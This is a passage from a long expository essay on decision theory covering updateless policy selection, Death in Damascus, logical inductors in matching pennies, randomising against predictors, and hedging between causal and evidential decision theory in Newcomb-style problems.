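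An agent might also decide how long to think. Paul Christiano noted that policy selection looks very close to UDT2, an informal version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses how long to think. Demski's agent can do something similar by choosing a rule that delays the decision. However, he points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that the agent will commit too soon unless its early beliefs are at least good enough for it to recognize how bad they are. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about these early beliefs.

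### Dependence at different stages of computation

In a passage he later added to his 2017 post, Demski discusses what this implies for dependence. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see what each gets, so the payoff is a function of the agent, but the agent inside the problem can't do this.

Demski thinks the agent can mostly recover the function by returning to an early stage of its own computation and working out what would follow from each rule. This takes only the ordinary conditional probabilities that an evidential decision theorist uses. But the function it recovers depends on how far back it goes. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the forecast varies with the agent's rule when seen from day f(n) but is constant when seen from day n. Demski concludes that there is no single correct account of what depends on the agent, only a series of accounts from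 different levels of processing power, some of which have most of the properties people want.

Demski extends Nesov's idea of dependence by having the agent act on the dependence it could see before working out the answer, which on Nesov's account removes the dependence. He is accordingly suspicious of theories that promise a better account of what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. He says the phrase "what would have happened" is so flexible that a theorist can make it mean whatever they think the agent should conclude.

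Some stages may still be better than others. The predictor's code determines which rules get the million, and an outsider could check this by running the predictor on each rule. In Agent Simulates Predictor, this check supports choosing at the early stage. In counterfactual mugging with an even digit, an outsider who ran both rules would find that refusing leaves the agent $100 better off, which supports choosing at the late stage. A defender of paying would have to say that the outsider should also count what would have happened with an odd digit, and the code doesn't settle whether the outsider should. Demski's claim seems strongest here.

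### Later doubts and repairs

By 2019, Demski had come to think that updateless decision theory was wrong in spirit. The theory tells an agent to choose its policy without learning anything first, but thinking longer is a way of learning. He still thought it wise for an agent to ignore some observations of the world when choosing a policy, but ignoring the results of its own calculations no longer seemed to make sense to him. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. But an agent that used all its calculations would again fail at Agent Simulates Predictor.

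Demski also worried that two such agents would race to make the most uninformed decision. Each gains by fixing its policy before the other does, so that the other has to adapt. In a bargaining game where two players share $10 if their demands are compatible, each might commit to demanding $9 before thinking about the other, and both would get nothing. The race also leaves less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder to choose well than a single act. He suggested that agents might instead learn from experience when to act as though they had not learned something.

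Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to say when that would be. They modify counterfactual mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the final toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega may pay $100, and there are two versions of how it decides:

- In version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. If these suggest that heads has probability h, a policy of paying gains $100 × (1 − h) and loses $10 × h on average. The agent should pay when h is below 10/11.
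- In version B, Omega pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, taken across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay whatever it saw. Suppose a certain run of practice tosses has probability r. By paying after that run, the agent adds $50 × r to its expected winnings and at most $10 × r to its expected losses.

The agent should therefore use the practice tosses when Omega holds them fixed, and ignore them when Omega doesn't. More generally, an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance will still make full use of an observation if its choice after that observation has a negligible effect on how likely each observation is and on how well it does after other observations. If calculations worked the same way, poor early beliefs would do much less harm, because the agent would override them with later beliefs unless it had a specific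 reason not to.

Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this to calculations. When an agent thinks for longer, all its beliefs shift a little at once, so it doesn't receive a neat list of observations. They propose to treat its entire set of beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor's beliefs are prices in a market, and a statement listing all the current prices is far longer than any statement the market is trading in, so the inductor has no probability for it. Eisenstat has found a way to give such long statements coherent probabilities. The agent would also need sensible beliefs about what follows from each possible response to such an observation, and Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures about which further conditions would guarantee that. Soto and Demski built an earlier version of the theory in 2023, which they said was not very good.

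## Matching pennies against a stronger predictor

An agent that fixes its policy early gains if the predictor foresees the policy and rewards it. Some predictors instead use their forecasts against the agent. The more closely such a forecast follows the agent's choice, the worse the agent does, so the agent would like the forecast not to depend on its choice.

### An appointment in Aleppo

Gibbard and Harper published the classic case in 1978, in one of the papers that introduced causal decision theory. They retell an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised in Damascus because he knew they would meet in Aleppo.

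In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book that gives a time and a city. The book was written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city written in the book and lives if he is in the other, so he is playing matching pennies for his life.

Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) uses the case to show how deliberating can change the beliefs a person started with. Whichever city the man leans towards, causal decision theory favours the other, as with heads and tails in matching pennies. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes a causal decision theorist who stops deliberating before he notices this. He had thought there was only a 0.01% chance that he would suddenly travel to Aleppo, so when Death speaks he becomes 99.99% sure that Damascus is the fatal city. He flees to Aleppo, although anyone who reasons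 this way should expect to find Death there.

Skyrms proposed that such a person should change his mind gradually. He becomes somewhat more confident that he will take the act that currently looks better, revises his beliefs about Death to match, and compares the acts again. Levinstein and Soares work through a version where the man values his life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1 and Death is never wrong. If the man starts out 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 to him and fleeing $899. He therefore becomes more inclined to flee, which makes fleeing look worse. If s is his probability of staying, the two acts are worth the same when

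1,000 × (1 − s) = 1,000 × s − 1,

which gives s = 0.5005. He then has no reason to lean further either way.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what he should do at that point. According to Levinstein and Soares, James Joyce would let him take either act, while Frank Arntzenius holds that the theory determines only what he should believe. Harper would have him choose at random with the same probabilities. Armendt sees no difficulty for the theory here, because the man is breaking a tie between acts that are equally good given his current beliefs. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon still calls it an open problem how causal decision theorists should respond when no choice is stable.

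The man believes that each act gives him about an even chance of living, but he is certain to die. *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes how a bookmaker could profit from this. While the man is choosing between cities at no cost, the bookmaker offers him a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He takes it because he expects, by his causal estimate, to gain 0.5 on average. Once he has acted, he treats his act as evidence about Death and expects to die. The bookmaker then offers him 0.5 for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts that too. He loses 0.5 overall whether he lives or dies.

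Evidential and functional decision theorists also die, but they don't make these bets. They expect Death to be wherever they go, so if fleeing costs $1, they stay.

### A learner that settles for almost nothing

The man in Damascus plays once. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a post from 2018, describes an agent that plays a similar game repeatedly. The agent relies on a logical inductor to estimate its payoffs, and it explores less and less often. Its opponent is a much stronger inductor that can work out which move the agent values most, but can't foresee when it will explore. The opponent wants to match the agent's move. The agent's payoffs are:

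| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays heads | ε | 1 |
| Agent plays tails | 1 | 0 |

Here ε is a small positive number, such as 0.01. The agent wants the two moves to differ, but if they match, it slightly prefers both to be heads.

Suppose for a moment that neither player could foresee the other. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Let q be the probability that the opponent plays heads. The agent then earns, on average:

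- εq + (1 − q) from heads
- q from tails

If one move had a higher payoff, the agent would always choose it, the opponent would always match it, and the agent would want to switch. The two moves must therefore have equal payoffs, which gives q = 1/(2 − ε). The agent's payoff is also 1/(2 − ε), or about 0.5025 when ε is 0.01. If the opponent gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the agent must play heads exactly half the time, because any other frequency would give the opponent a reason to favour one side.

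The agent can't reach this equilibrium against the stronger opponent, which plays whichever side the agent judges better. The agent gets ε if that side is heads and nothing if it is tails, and can get 1 only by exploring.

In the long run, the agent's estimate for tails settles at ε, the same as for heads, rather than at 0. If the agent played tails only when exploring, the opponent would expect heads in those rounds, so tails would pay 1 every time and the estimate for tails would rise. Once it passed ε, the agent would start to choose tails deliberately, the opponent would match it, and the estimate would fall again.

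The agent gets 1 for playing tails in an exploratory round and 0 for playing it in any other round, so tails can average ε only if a fraction ε of the rounds with tails are exploratory. When ε is 0.01, the agent deliberately plays tails and loses 99 times for each exploratory win. If it explores by playing tails in one round in a million, it plays tails in about 100 rounds in a million and heads in the rest. As it explores less, it comes to play heads almost always and earns about 0.01 per round, a fiftieth of the equilibrium payoff.

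The agent's beliefs about the opponent follow from these frequencies. The probability that the opponent plays tails is about 0 given that the agent plays heads, and about 1 − ε, or 0.99 in this example, given that the agent plays tails. The agent has therefore learned that the opponent's move varies with its own.

In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, a similar agent failed to discover its influence because it tried the alternative only while exploring. Here the agent also chooses tails on purpose, so it learns what happens when the opponent foresees tails. But the 0.99 is an average over deliberate rounds, which the agent always loses, and exploratory rounds, which it always wins, because the opponent responds to the move the agent prefers, not directly to the move it makes.

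This agent would do much better if it explored more. If it chose its move in every round by flipping a coin that the opponent couldn't predict, it would earn at least 1/2 on average.

An agent that can't hide its choice still does well to choose heads, since that is the better of the two matched outcomes. Levinstein and Soares give the man in Damascus a similar option. He can go to either city for nothing or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods, which he values at $1,501. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to him. His payoffs are:

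| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Man stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Man climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, the man would be better off in either city than on Olympus, so a causal decision theorist never climbs. He goes to a city, meets Death there and gets nothing. Evidential and functional decision theorists can't avoid Death either, but they can choose where to meet him, so they climb Olympus and get the $500.

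### When the agent's move tells it nothing

The post on logical inductors also shows what happens when there are "no subjective dependencies", meaning that, in the long run, the agent's probabilities for the opponent's move are the same whichever move the agent supposes it makes. The agent above fails this condition, since its probability that the opponent plays tails is 0 when it supposes that it plays heads and 0.99 when it supposes that it plays tails.

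If every player meets the condition, their play converges to a correlated equilibrium. This is a long-run pattern of joint moves in which no player who knows the pattern and their own move in a round could do better by switching to another move. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but correlated equilibria also allow the players' moves to vary together.

The proof adapts a 1997 result about players who make well-calibrated forecasts. A logical inductor becomes calibrated, so events it prices at 60% happen about 60% of the time. It plays heads only when heads is the best reply to its beliefs about the opponent. Heads is then also the best reply to the average of its beliefs over all the rounds in which it plays heads. Because the inductor is calibrated, that average matches what the opponent does in those rounds, so heads is the best reply to the opponent's actual behaviour.

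The last step requires the condition. The agent facing the stronger opponent also plays heads because its estimates don't favour tails, but it bases its estimate for tails on the assumption that the opponent would usually have played tails too. When the agent plays heads, the opponent almost always plays heads, and the best reply to heads is tails.

In matching pennies, the result determines how the two players behave. Let HT be the share of rounds in which the agent plays heads and the opponent plays tails, and similarly for HH, TH and TT. If the opponent gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a correlated equilibrium requires that:

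- the agent doesn't gain by switching from heads, so HT ≥ (1 − ε) × HH
- the agent doesn't gain by switching from tails, so (1 − ε) × TH ≥ TT
- the opponent doesn't gain by switching from heads, so HH ≥ TH
- the opponent doesn't gain by switching from tails, so TT ≥ HT

These combine into a chain that ends where it began:

HT ≥ (1 − ε) × HH ≥ (1 − ε) × TH ≥ TT ≥ HT.

All the terms must therefore be equal. The agent plays heads half the time, the opponent plays heads with frequency 1/(2 − ε), and the agent earns 1/(2 − ε), just as in the Nash equilibrium. Losing control over the opponent's move raises the agent's payoff from about 0.01 to about 0.5.

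Other games allow more varied outcomes. In chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose a rich trader in one driver's market bets against swerving on even days, and another does the same in the other driver's market on odd days. Each driver learns when the other will go straight, and swerves on those days. The pattern can continue after the traders run out of money, because a driver who tries going straight on the other's day crashes. The drivers have reached a correlated equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium of the single game. The post calls the example contrived and doesn't prove that such patterns are common.

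The condition can wrongly indicate that an agent has no control over a forecast, as it would have in Garrabrant's example. Each day the agent already knew the market's price, so supposing that it took the $5 or the $10 made no difference to the price, but its long-run habits still determined the price. An agent that passes the test can conclude that a single move doesn't affect the forecast, but its policy still might.

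It may also be hard to tell in advance when the condition holds. The post applies it to players with at least roughly as much computing power as their opponents. A commenter asked for a proof in some non-trivial case, such as two perfectly symmetric players. Equal power doesn't seem to be enough, because an agent playing against its exact copy could often infer the copy's move from its own.

### What the predictor can foresee about a coin

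An agent that wants to remove its control over a forecast can let chance choose its act. Whether this works depends on what the predictor knows about the chance process. With ε at 0.01, the possibilities are:

| What the predictor foresees | Agent's best policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| How each random draw comes out | Always play heads | 0.01 |
| Only the probabilities | Play heads slightly more than half the time | Just under 0.505 |
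| Neither | Play heads with probability 0.5025, if it knows nothing about the forecast | 0.5025 |

If the predictor foresees the result of each coin toss, it will match the agent in every round. The agent then gains nothing by tossing a coin, which only makes it play tails half the time.

If the predictor knows only the probabilities, its best forecast is whichever side is more likely. The agent can't control whether a particular draw matches the forecast, but it can control the forecast through its policy. If it leans slightly towards heads, the predictor forecasts heads every time. The agent then wins in almost half the rounds and collects ε in the rest. This earns it slightly more than the Nash equilibrium, so even in matching pennies an agent can benefit from some control over the forecast.

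A predictor that foresees neither the draws nor the probabilities has to guess. If the agent has a good idea of what the guess will be, it can play the other side and doesn't need to randomise. If it has no idea, randomising guarantees it 0.5025 whatever the forecast.

Randomising brings a smaller gain in Newcomb's problem, as it did against the predictor with a 95% cutoff. In *Cheating Omega*, the agent tosses two quantum coins and takes both boxes only if both land tails. Omega still fills the opaque box, because one-boxing is more likely, and the agent averages $250 more than it would by always one-boxing. The advantage remains $250 if Omega randomly reverses one forecast in a hundred, because the agent still collects the extra $1,000 a quarter of the time.

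Someone can always change the rules to prevent this. A commenter pointed out that Nozick's original paper already has such a rule: the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will deliberately randomise. Armendt mentions that Paul Weirich made a similar change to Death in Damascus, in which Death stops keeping his appointments and hunts down anyone who tosses a coin. Under such a rule, the agent still controls the predictor's behaviour, because the predictor responds to the decision to randomise.

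The source of the randomness also matters. Computers usually make "random" choices with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence with no obvious pattern. Anyone who knows the program and the seed, and has enough computing power, can produce the same sequence. An agent that chooses this way therefore hides its choice from a weak predictor but not from a much stronger one. Levinstein and Soares describe the causal decision theorist in Damascus as tossing a pseudorandom coin in his head. Death can predict how the coin will land and he can't, so he dies every time.

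With a physical source such as a quantum measurement, extra computing power doesn't help the predictor. The outcome doesn't follow from the agent's code, so the predictor would need information about the measurement itself. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, no such information exists beforehand. An ordinary coin toss is an intermediate case, since a predictor that knew enough about the agent's hand and the air might be able to calculate how the coin would land.

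An agent that plays many rounds can test which kind of predictor it faces by choosing with a quantum coin in some rounds and a pseudorandom generator in others. If the predictor matches the generator every time but the quantum coin only half the time, it is probably working out the generator's sequence. If it also matches 20 fair quantum tosses in a row, the agent should suspect that the predictor can foresee those too, since luck would produce such a run only about once in a million attempts. The agent gives up little by running the test, because it wants to randomise anyway unless the predictor can foresee the draws. Someone playing against Death doesn't get enough rounds to try it.

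### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" gives the man in Damascus a third option. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin to choose the man's city. Death can predict whether the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. If the man chooses a city himself, Death will almost certainly be there.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the argument with life worth 10 and a fee of Δ. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. The causal expected payoffs are:

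- going to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − x)
- staying in Damascus: 10x
- tossing the coin: 5 − Δ

The values of going and staying add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. A causal decision theorist therefore never pays for the coin, however low the fee. But people who pay survive half the time, while almost everyone who chooses for himself dies. Ahmed thinks paying is obviously rational and that causal decision theory must be false. Levinstein and Soares agree, and doubt that even committed defenders of the theory would refuse the coin if they were really in Damascus.

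Evidential decision theorists pay for the coin toss because tossing is evidence that they will live. Functional decision theorists pay for it because Death's location depends on their decision procedure if they choose a city themselves, but is unconnected to how the coin lands.

Lu accepts the calculation but denies that paying is the only rational choice. Deliberation leaves a causal decision theorist evenly divided between the cities and certain that he won't pay. If he can then choose at random in his head, or toss his own penny, he gets what the merchant is selling without paying for it.

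This reply depends on what Death can foresee. Schwarz examines the possibilities in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. When a causal decision theorist's deliberation ends in a tie, something has to break it, and Death may or may not be able to foresee the result. On a first analysis, the average scores are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
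|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential decision theorist does worse in the first two cases because he either pays for something he could have had for free or chooses a city and dies there. Ahmed's objection depends on the third case, where Death can predict the free coin but not the one for sale.

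Schwarz doubts that a causal decision theorist would remain undecided in that case. While the man is undecided he expects to die, so every choice looks better than indecision. But if he leans towards one city, the other looks better, and if he becomes sure that he will pay for the toss, going straight to a city looks just as safe and saves the fee, so no state of mind is stable. Schwarz finds this awkward, but suggests that the theory might need an extra rule for such cases, and that resolving to pay is the best of the unstable states.

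He also tries to weaken the intuition that the man should pay by supposing that the merchant's fee is both of the man's arms. Once the man is sure he will pay, he no longer expects Death to be in any particular city, so he could keep his arms and still have an even chance of living. Paying then looks less obviously rational. An evidential decision theorist would answer that the man can't use this reasoning to choose a city, because Death will have foreseen that too.

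Lu also questions whether the third case makes sense, because it is unclear how Death could know how the man's deliberation will end if the man can't. Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour, but that record contains no similar meetings with Death. If the man had survived many such meetings, it would be irrational for him to believe that Death predicted well. Death might instead simulate the man's thinking, but Lu argues that the simulation would reach the same tie and be unable to break it.

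The argument about simulation doesn't work for an agent that breaks ties with a fixed rule. A program may not be able to predict what its own rule will return, but a stronger predictor can run the whole program, including the rule. Levinstein and Soares's pseudorandom coin is this kind of tie-breaker. Lu's doubt is reasonable if the man's brain breaks ties by a truly random process, but then Death can't foresee the result and Ahmed's objection no longer applies.

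Lu's final argument compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the shots he has faced. The kicker has a device that will randomise the direction of the shot but leave a small scar on his hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's face and muscles right up to the kick. The kicker should use the device, because it deprives the goalkeeper of the information he needs. In the second case, the goalkeeper predicts the shot as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the device is pointless in this case because it can't change where the goalkeeper will dive. Lu also thinks Death is in the same position as this second goalkeeper.

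The comparison is less convincing if one accepts the second goalkeeper's record. If he still saves 99% of shots with his eyes closed, kickers who choose for themselves score once in a hundred attempts, while those who use the device score about half the time. Most people probably imagine that a goalkeeper who closed his eyes would start to miss, in which case the device would be useless. People who think the record would hold have the same reason to use the device as to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

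Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death has these powers and they can't randomise for free. In Lu's view, their situation is bad and rationality requires only that they do as well as they can in it. Two-boxers say the same about Newcomb's problem, where the excuse is better because a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty could not have got more than $1,000 from the boxes in front of him. But a man who dies in Aleppo would have lived if he had stayed in Damascus. A reliable Death ensures that he almost never chooses the city where he would survive.

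## Choosing when control is uncertain

An agent may run out of proofs, experiments and time before it learns whether a forecast depends on its choice. It still has to choose, so it needs to know how likely that dependence must be before it should act as if it controls the forecast.

### How likely control has to be

Let q be the agent's probability that the forecast would match whichever act it chose. With probability 1 − q, the forecast is fixed, so Omega has forecast the same thing whatever the agent does. Let r be the probability that a fixed forecast is a forecast of one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, the agent then expects:

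- from one-boxing, q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000
- from two-boxing, $1,000 + (1 − q) × r × $1,000,000

The term with r appears in both lines and cancels. One-boxing is therefore better when

q × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

that is, when q is above 0.001. The agent doesn't have to guess what a fixed forecast would be. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it controls the forecast, it still expects to gain $9,000 by one-boxing.

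This agrees with the accuracy threshold of 0.5005 if a fixed forecast is equally likely to predict either choice. Such a forecast is right half the time, so Omega's overall accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. When q is 0.001, that is 0.5005. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a q of 0.2, and 99% to a q of 0.98.

An agent that estimates q from Omega's record in this way may overestimate it. Take the predictor who reads people's inclinations from their faces, when nine in ten people follow their inclination. She is right 90% of the time, which suggests a q of 0.8. But resisting an inclination at the last moment doesn't change the face she saw, so the true q is 0.

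In matching pennies, suppose the opponent copies the agent's choice with probability q and otherwise plays at random. An agent that simply picks a side wins only if the opponent isn't copying and happens to play the other side, which has probability (1 − q)/2. If the agent instead tosses a coin that the opponent can't foresee, it wins half the time whatever q is. The coin therefore adds

1/2 − (1 − q)/2 = q/2,

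and the agent should buy it at any price below q/2. For the man in Damascus who values his life at 10, this means a fee of up to 5q. He should pay up to 4.95 if he is 99% sure that Death foresees his own choices but not the coin, and up to 0.5 if he thinks there is a 10% chance of this.

Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the agent's best choice here depends on what the opponent does when it isn't copying. If the opponent then plays heads 80% of the time, the agent can show tails and win with probability 0.8 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that the opponent copies. Flipping a free coin is better only if q is above 0.375.

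These calculations treat q as an ordinary probability, although whether one program's output depends on another's may be a purely mathematical question. Wei Dai makes a similar assumption in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent maximises expected utility over its uncertainty about what various programs do. He calls this a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

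A causal decision theorist has the more basic objection that q has no role in the comparison, because she uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. She can still agree that Omega probably modelled her reasoning and that her choice is good evidence about the opaque box.

Some philosophers who reject standard causal decision theory would still exclude q. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory but some of Ahmed's examples support evidential decision theory, so a new account is needed. On his account, an act's merit depends on how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent does it and everything the decision doesn't causally affect stays as it actually is. That includes the contents of the opaque box.

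Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* instead extends the networks that causal decision theorists use so that they also represent uncertainty about correlated computations. An agent that reasons with such a network one-boxes. More evidence about Omega can't settle which approach is right, because the two sides may agree on q and disagree only about whether it should affect the choice.

### Hedging between decision theories

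An agent can also be unsure which decision theory is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that it should then hedge. If much more is at stake according to one theory than another, and the agent's credences (degrees of belief) in the two aren't very different, it should follow the theory with more at stake.

One way to do this is to weight each theory's expected payoffs by the agent's credence in it. Let c be its credence that dependence without causation should count. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by

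c × (q × $1,000,000 − $1,000) − (1 − c) × $1,000,

which simplifies to c × q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. The agent should therefore one-box when c × q is above 0.001. For example, an agent that is 99% confident in causal decision theory and gives itself an even chance of controlling the forecast has a c × q of 0.005, so it one-boxes and expects to be $4,000 better off.

This adds payoffs calculated under rival theories. Doing the same with moral theories would be hard to justify, since they may have no common scale of value. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier for decision theories, because evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are. The agent can therefore use its own values in both calculations.

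The first of three arguments for hedging uses two versions of Newcomb's problem in which Omega is 99% accurate. In one, the clear box is empty. Taking it makes no difference according to causal decision theory, but lowers the expected payoff by $980,000 according to evidential decision theory. Someone with 90% credence in causal decision theory therefore loses nothing by leaving it. In the other, the clear box holds $980,000. The evidential calculation then gives $990,000 for either choice, so she loses nothing by taking both boxes. Neither theory on its own recommends both leaving the empty box and taking the full one.

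Another of their arguments concerns a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. An agent about to choose between boxes of medicine can pay $5 to read it. According to either theory, the agent would do slightly better to save the $5 and make the choice that theory recommends. But with several lives at stake, it seems reckless not to read the book.

The remaining argument uses two versions of Newcomb's problem with a stick of gum:

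| | Clear box | Opaque box, if Omega forecast one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Gum | A million doses of a cure |
| Second version | A million doses of a cure | A million doses of a cure, and gum |

In both versions, the opaque box is empty if Omega forecast two-boxing. Intuitively, you should one-box in the first version and two-box in the second. According to MacAskill and colleagues, evidential decision theorists one-box in both and causal decision theorists two-box in both, so neither theory can explain both intuitions. Hedging between the theories can, because someone who hedges follows whichever theory implies that a million lives are at stake and gives up the gum.

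William MacAskill had presented the second version years earlier, in the discussion under his post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* (wdmacaskill, 2013). Yudkowsky replied that an agent could two-box in that version simply because it isn't completely certain that Omega predicts it perfectly.

The calculation with q supports him. Let M be the value of a million doses and g the value of the gum. One-boxing is better in the second version only if q × (M + g) is greater than M. If the gum is worth a billionth as much as the doses, q has to be above 0.999999999. Even an evidential decision theorist would two-box if Omega were only 99% accurate, so the second version supports hedging only if the predictor is almost perfect. MacAskill and colleagues ran a study in which people were more likely to one-box when the evidential stakes were higher, but doubts about the predictor could produce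 that pattern too.

The first version supports hedging better. Someone who is confident in causal decision theory but leaves the gum can't explain this by doubting the predictor, because the theory favours taking the gum whether or not the predictor is reliable.

### The wager and its critics

The wager applies to altruists. In the basic case, the clear box holds one dose of a cure, and the opaque box holds ten if a 99% accurate predictor forecast one-boxing. The evidential calculation gives an average of 9.9 lives saved for one-boxing and 1.1 for two-boxing, a difference of 8.8. The causal calculation gives one more life saved for two-boxing. An agent that is 99% confident in causal decision theory should two-box if nobody else is involved, since 0.01 × 8.8 is less than 0.99 × 1.

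But many other people, now or in the future, may face similar choices and reason in similar ways. Suppose each of them is one percentage point more likely to one-box if the agent does. Each then adds 0.088 lives to the evidential stakes and nothing to the causal stakes. The evidential stakes outweigh the agent's confidence in causal decision theory once they reach 99 lives, which takes about 1,025 such people. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

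"The Evidentialist's Wager" concludes that an altruist who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should usually act like an evidential decision theorist. According to the paper, the argument works equally well for functional decision theory.

Some of the other choosers might have opposite aims. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who faces the same kind of boxes with half as much money and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the work of the agent's charity. If the agent one-boxes, the twin does too, which cuts the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800 while the causal stakes stay at $10,000. They argue that good and evil twins are very unlikely to balance exactly among a vast number of similar agents, so the evidential stakes will still be large.

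A critic answered that an imbalance between good and evil twins helps only if the agent knows which kind is more common. If the agent thinks each kind is equally likely to outnumber the other, one-boxing gives it no evidence of a better world overall. This seems right, so the wager works only if the agent has some reason to expect more good twins. Defenders have suggested that evolution favours some values over others, and that the agent's own existence is weak evidence that minds like it tend to share its values.

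Another critic rejects evidential decision theory outright because its followers pay in XOR blackmail, the problem of the termite letter. The theory's stakes can't influence an agent that gives it no credence. A defender could base the wager on functional decision theory instead, since functional decision theorists refuse to pay. But they count only people whose choices depend on a shared procedure, so they might count far fewer than 1,025 people.

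Hedging also leads to a regress. An agent that is unsure which decision theory is right may also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty. For example, it might give some credence to the rule that it should follow whichever theory it thinks most likely, instead of hedging. It then needs another theory to choose between hedging and that rule, and it may be unsure about that theory too. MacAskill argued in 2013 that the regress was harmless, but he and his colleagues later described it as a major challenge and assumed that someone would find a solution. Nozick had already proposed a way to weight the two theories that avoids the regress. He thought both gave reasons for action, so his weights measured the strength of those reasons rather than his confidence that one theory was true.

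In an infinite universe, the wager becomes suspiciously hard to resist. There would be infinitely many exact copies of the agent, and the total number of lives saved would be infinite whatever they chose. To compare its options, the agent could add up the expected value within larger and larger regions around itself. The evidential stakes then grow without limit, so any credence in evidential decision theory above zero is enough to favor one-boxing. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this method's ranking of two worlds can change when the same people, with the same welfare, are moved around in space.

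Yudkowsky had raised a similar worry in 2013 by mentioning Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, and the tiny chance that he is honest seems to justify paying. MacAskill replied that this problem affects every attempt to handle uncertainty about how one should act. He added that an agent that limits how much any outcome can count in ordinary decisions should do the same when it weighs theories.

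### Forming and cutting links

An agent can change q as well as estimate it, by making itself easier or harder to predict. In Newcomb's problem, if a fixed forecast is equally likely to be one-boxing or two-boxing, an agent that one-boxes gains $50,000 on average each time it raises q by 0.1. In matching pennies, an agent that picks a side loses 0.05 each time q rises by 0.1.

A commenter on Demski's *Predictable Exploration* suggested that an agent should choose its policy so that it forms correlations that benefit it and breaks those that could be used against it.

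An agent can form a link in two ways. It can compute something, such as another player's move, and let its own act depend on the result. It can also decide by a short, general line of reasoning that others can follow, so that their forecasts depend on its act. An agent that wants the million needs the second kind of link. If it merely computes Omega's forecast and acts accordingly, its act will match the forecast whether that forecast is one-boxing or two-boxing.

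An agent can cut a link between its choice and a forecast by computing the forecast and doing the opposite, or by letting an unpredictable process choose for it. The commenter noted that an agent playing matching pennies against a stronger predictor can't do the opposite, because it can't compute the forecast in time. It has to rely on a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. The commenter added that the agent doesn't need to hide that it will toss a coin, because the result is still hard to predict.

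An agent has to know how valuable a link between its choice and a forecast would be before it decides whether to form one. Suppose an agent finds that another program is reading its code. If that program rewards agents whose acts it can foresee, the agent should simplify its reasoning. If the program bets against them, the agent should choose by tossing coins. To tell which kind of program it faces, the agent must know what the program would do with an accurate forecast and what it would do without one. But that requires knowing what depends on the agent's policy, which is what the agent was trying to find out.

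The commenter recognised this problem. The agent could try being predictable for a while, but it might foresee its own trials, which is the usual difficulty with predictable exploration. A participant in the discussion suggested using the chicken rule again at this level, so that the agent would adopt any pattern of links it had proved it wouldn't adopt. The participant expected the same problems to return in a new form, and thought that repeating the process as many times as the agent can might be the best anyone can do.

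The advice is more useful when the agent already knows the payoffs. For example, a designer can make a program for Newcomb's problem simple enough to predict, and can use a quantum coin to make a program for matching pennies unpredictable.

### Two agents that predict each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player is both a predictor and an agent with its own payoffs. Suppose the agent's payoffs are:

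| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

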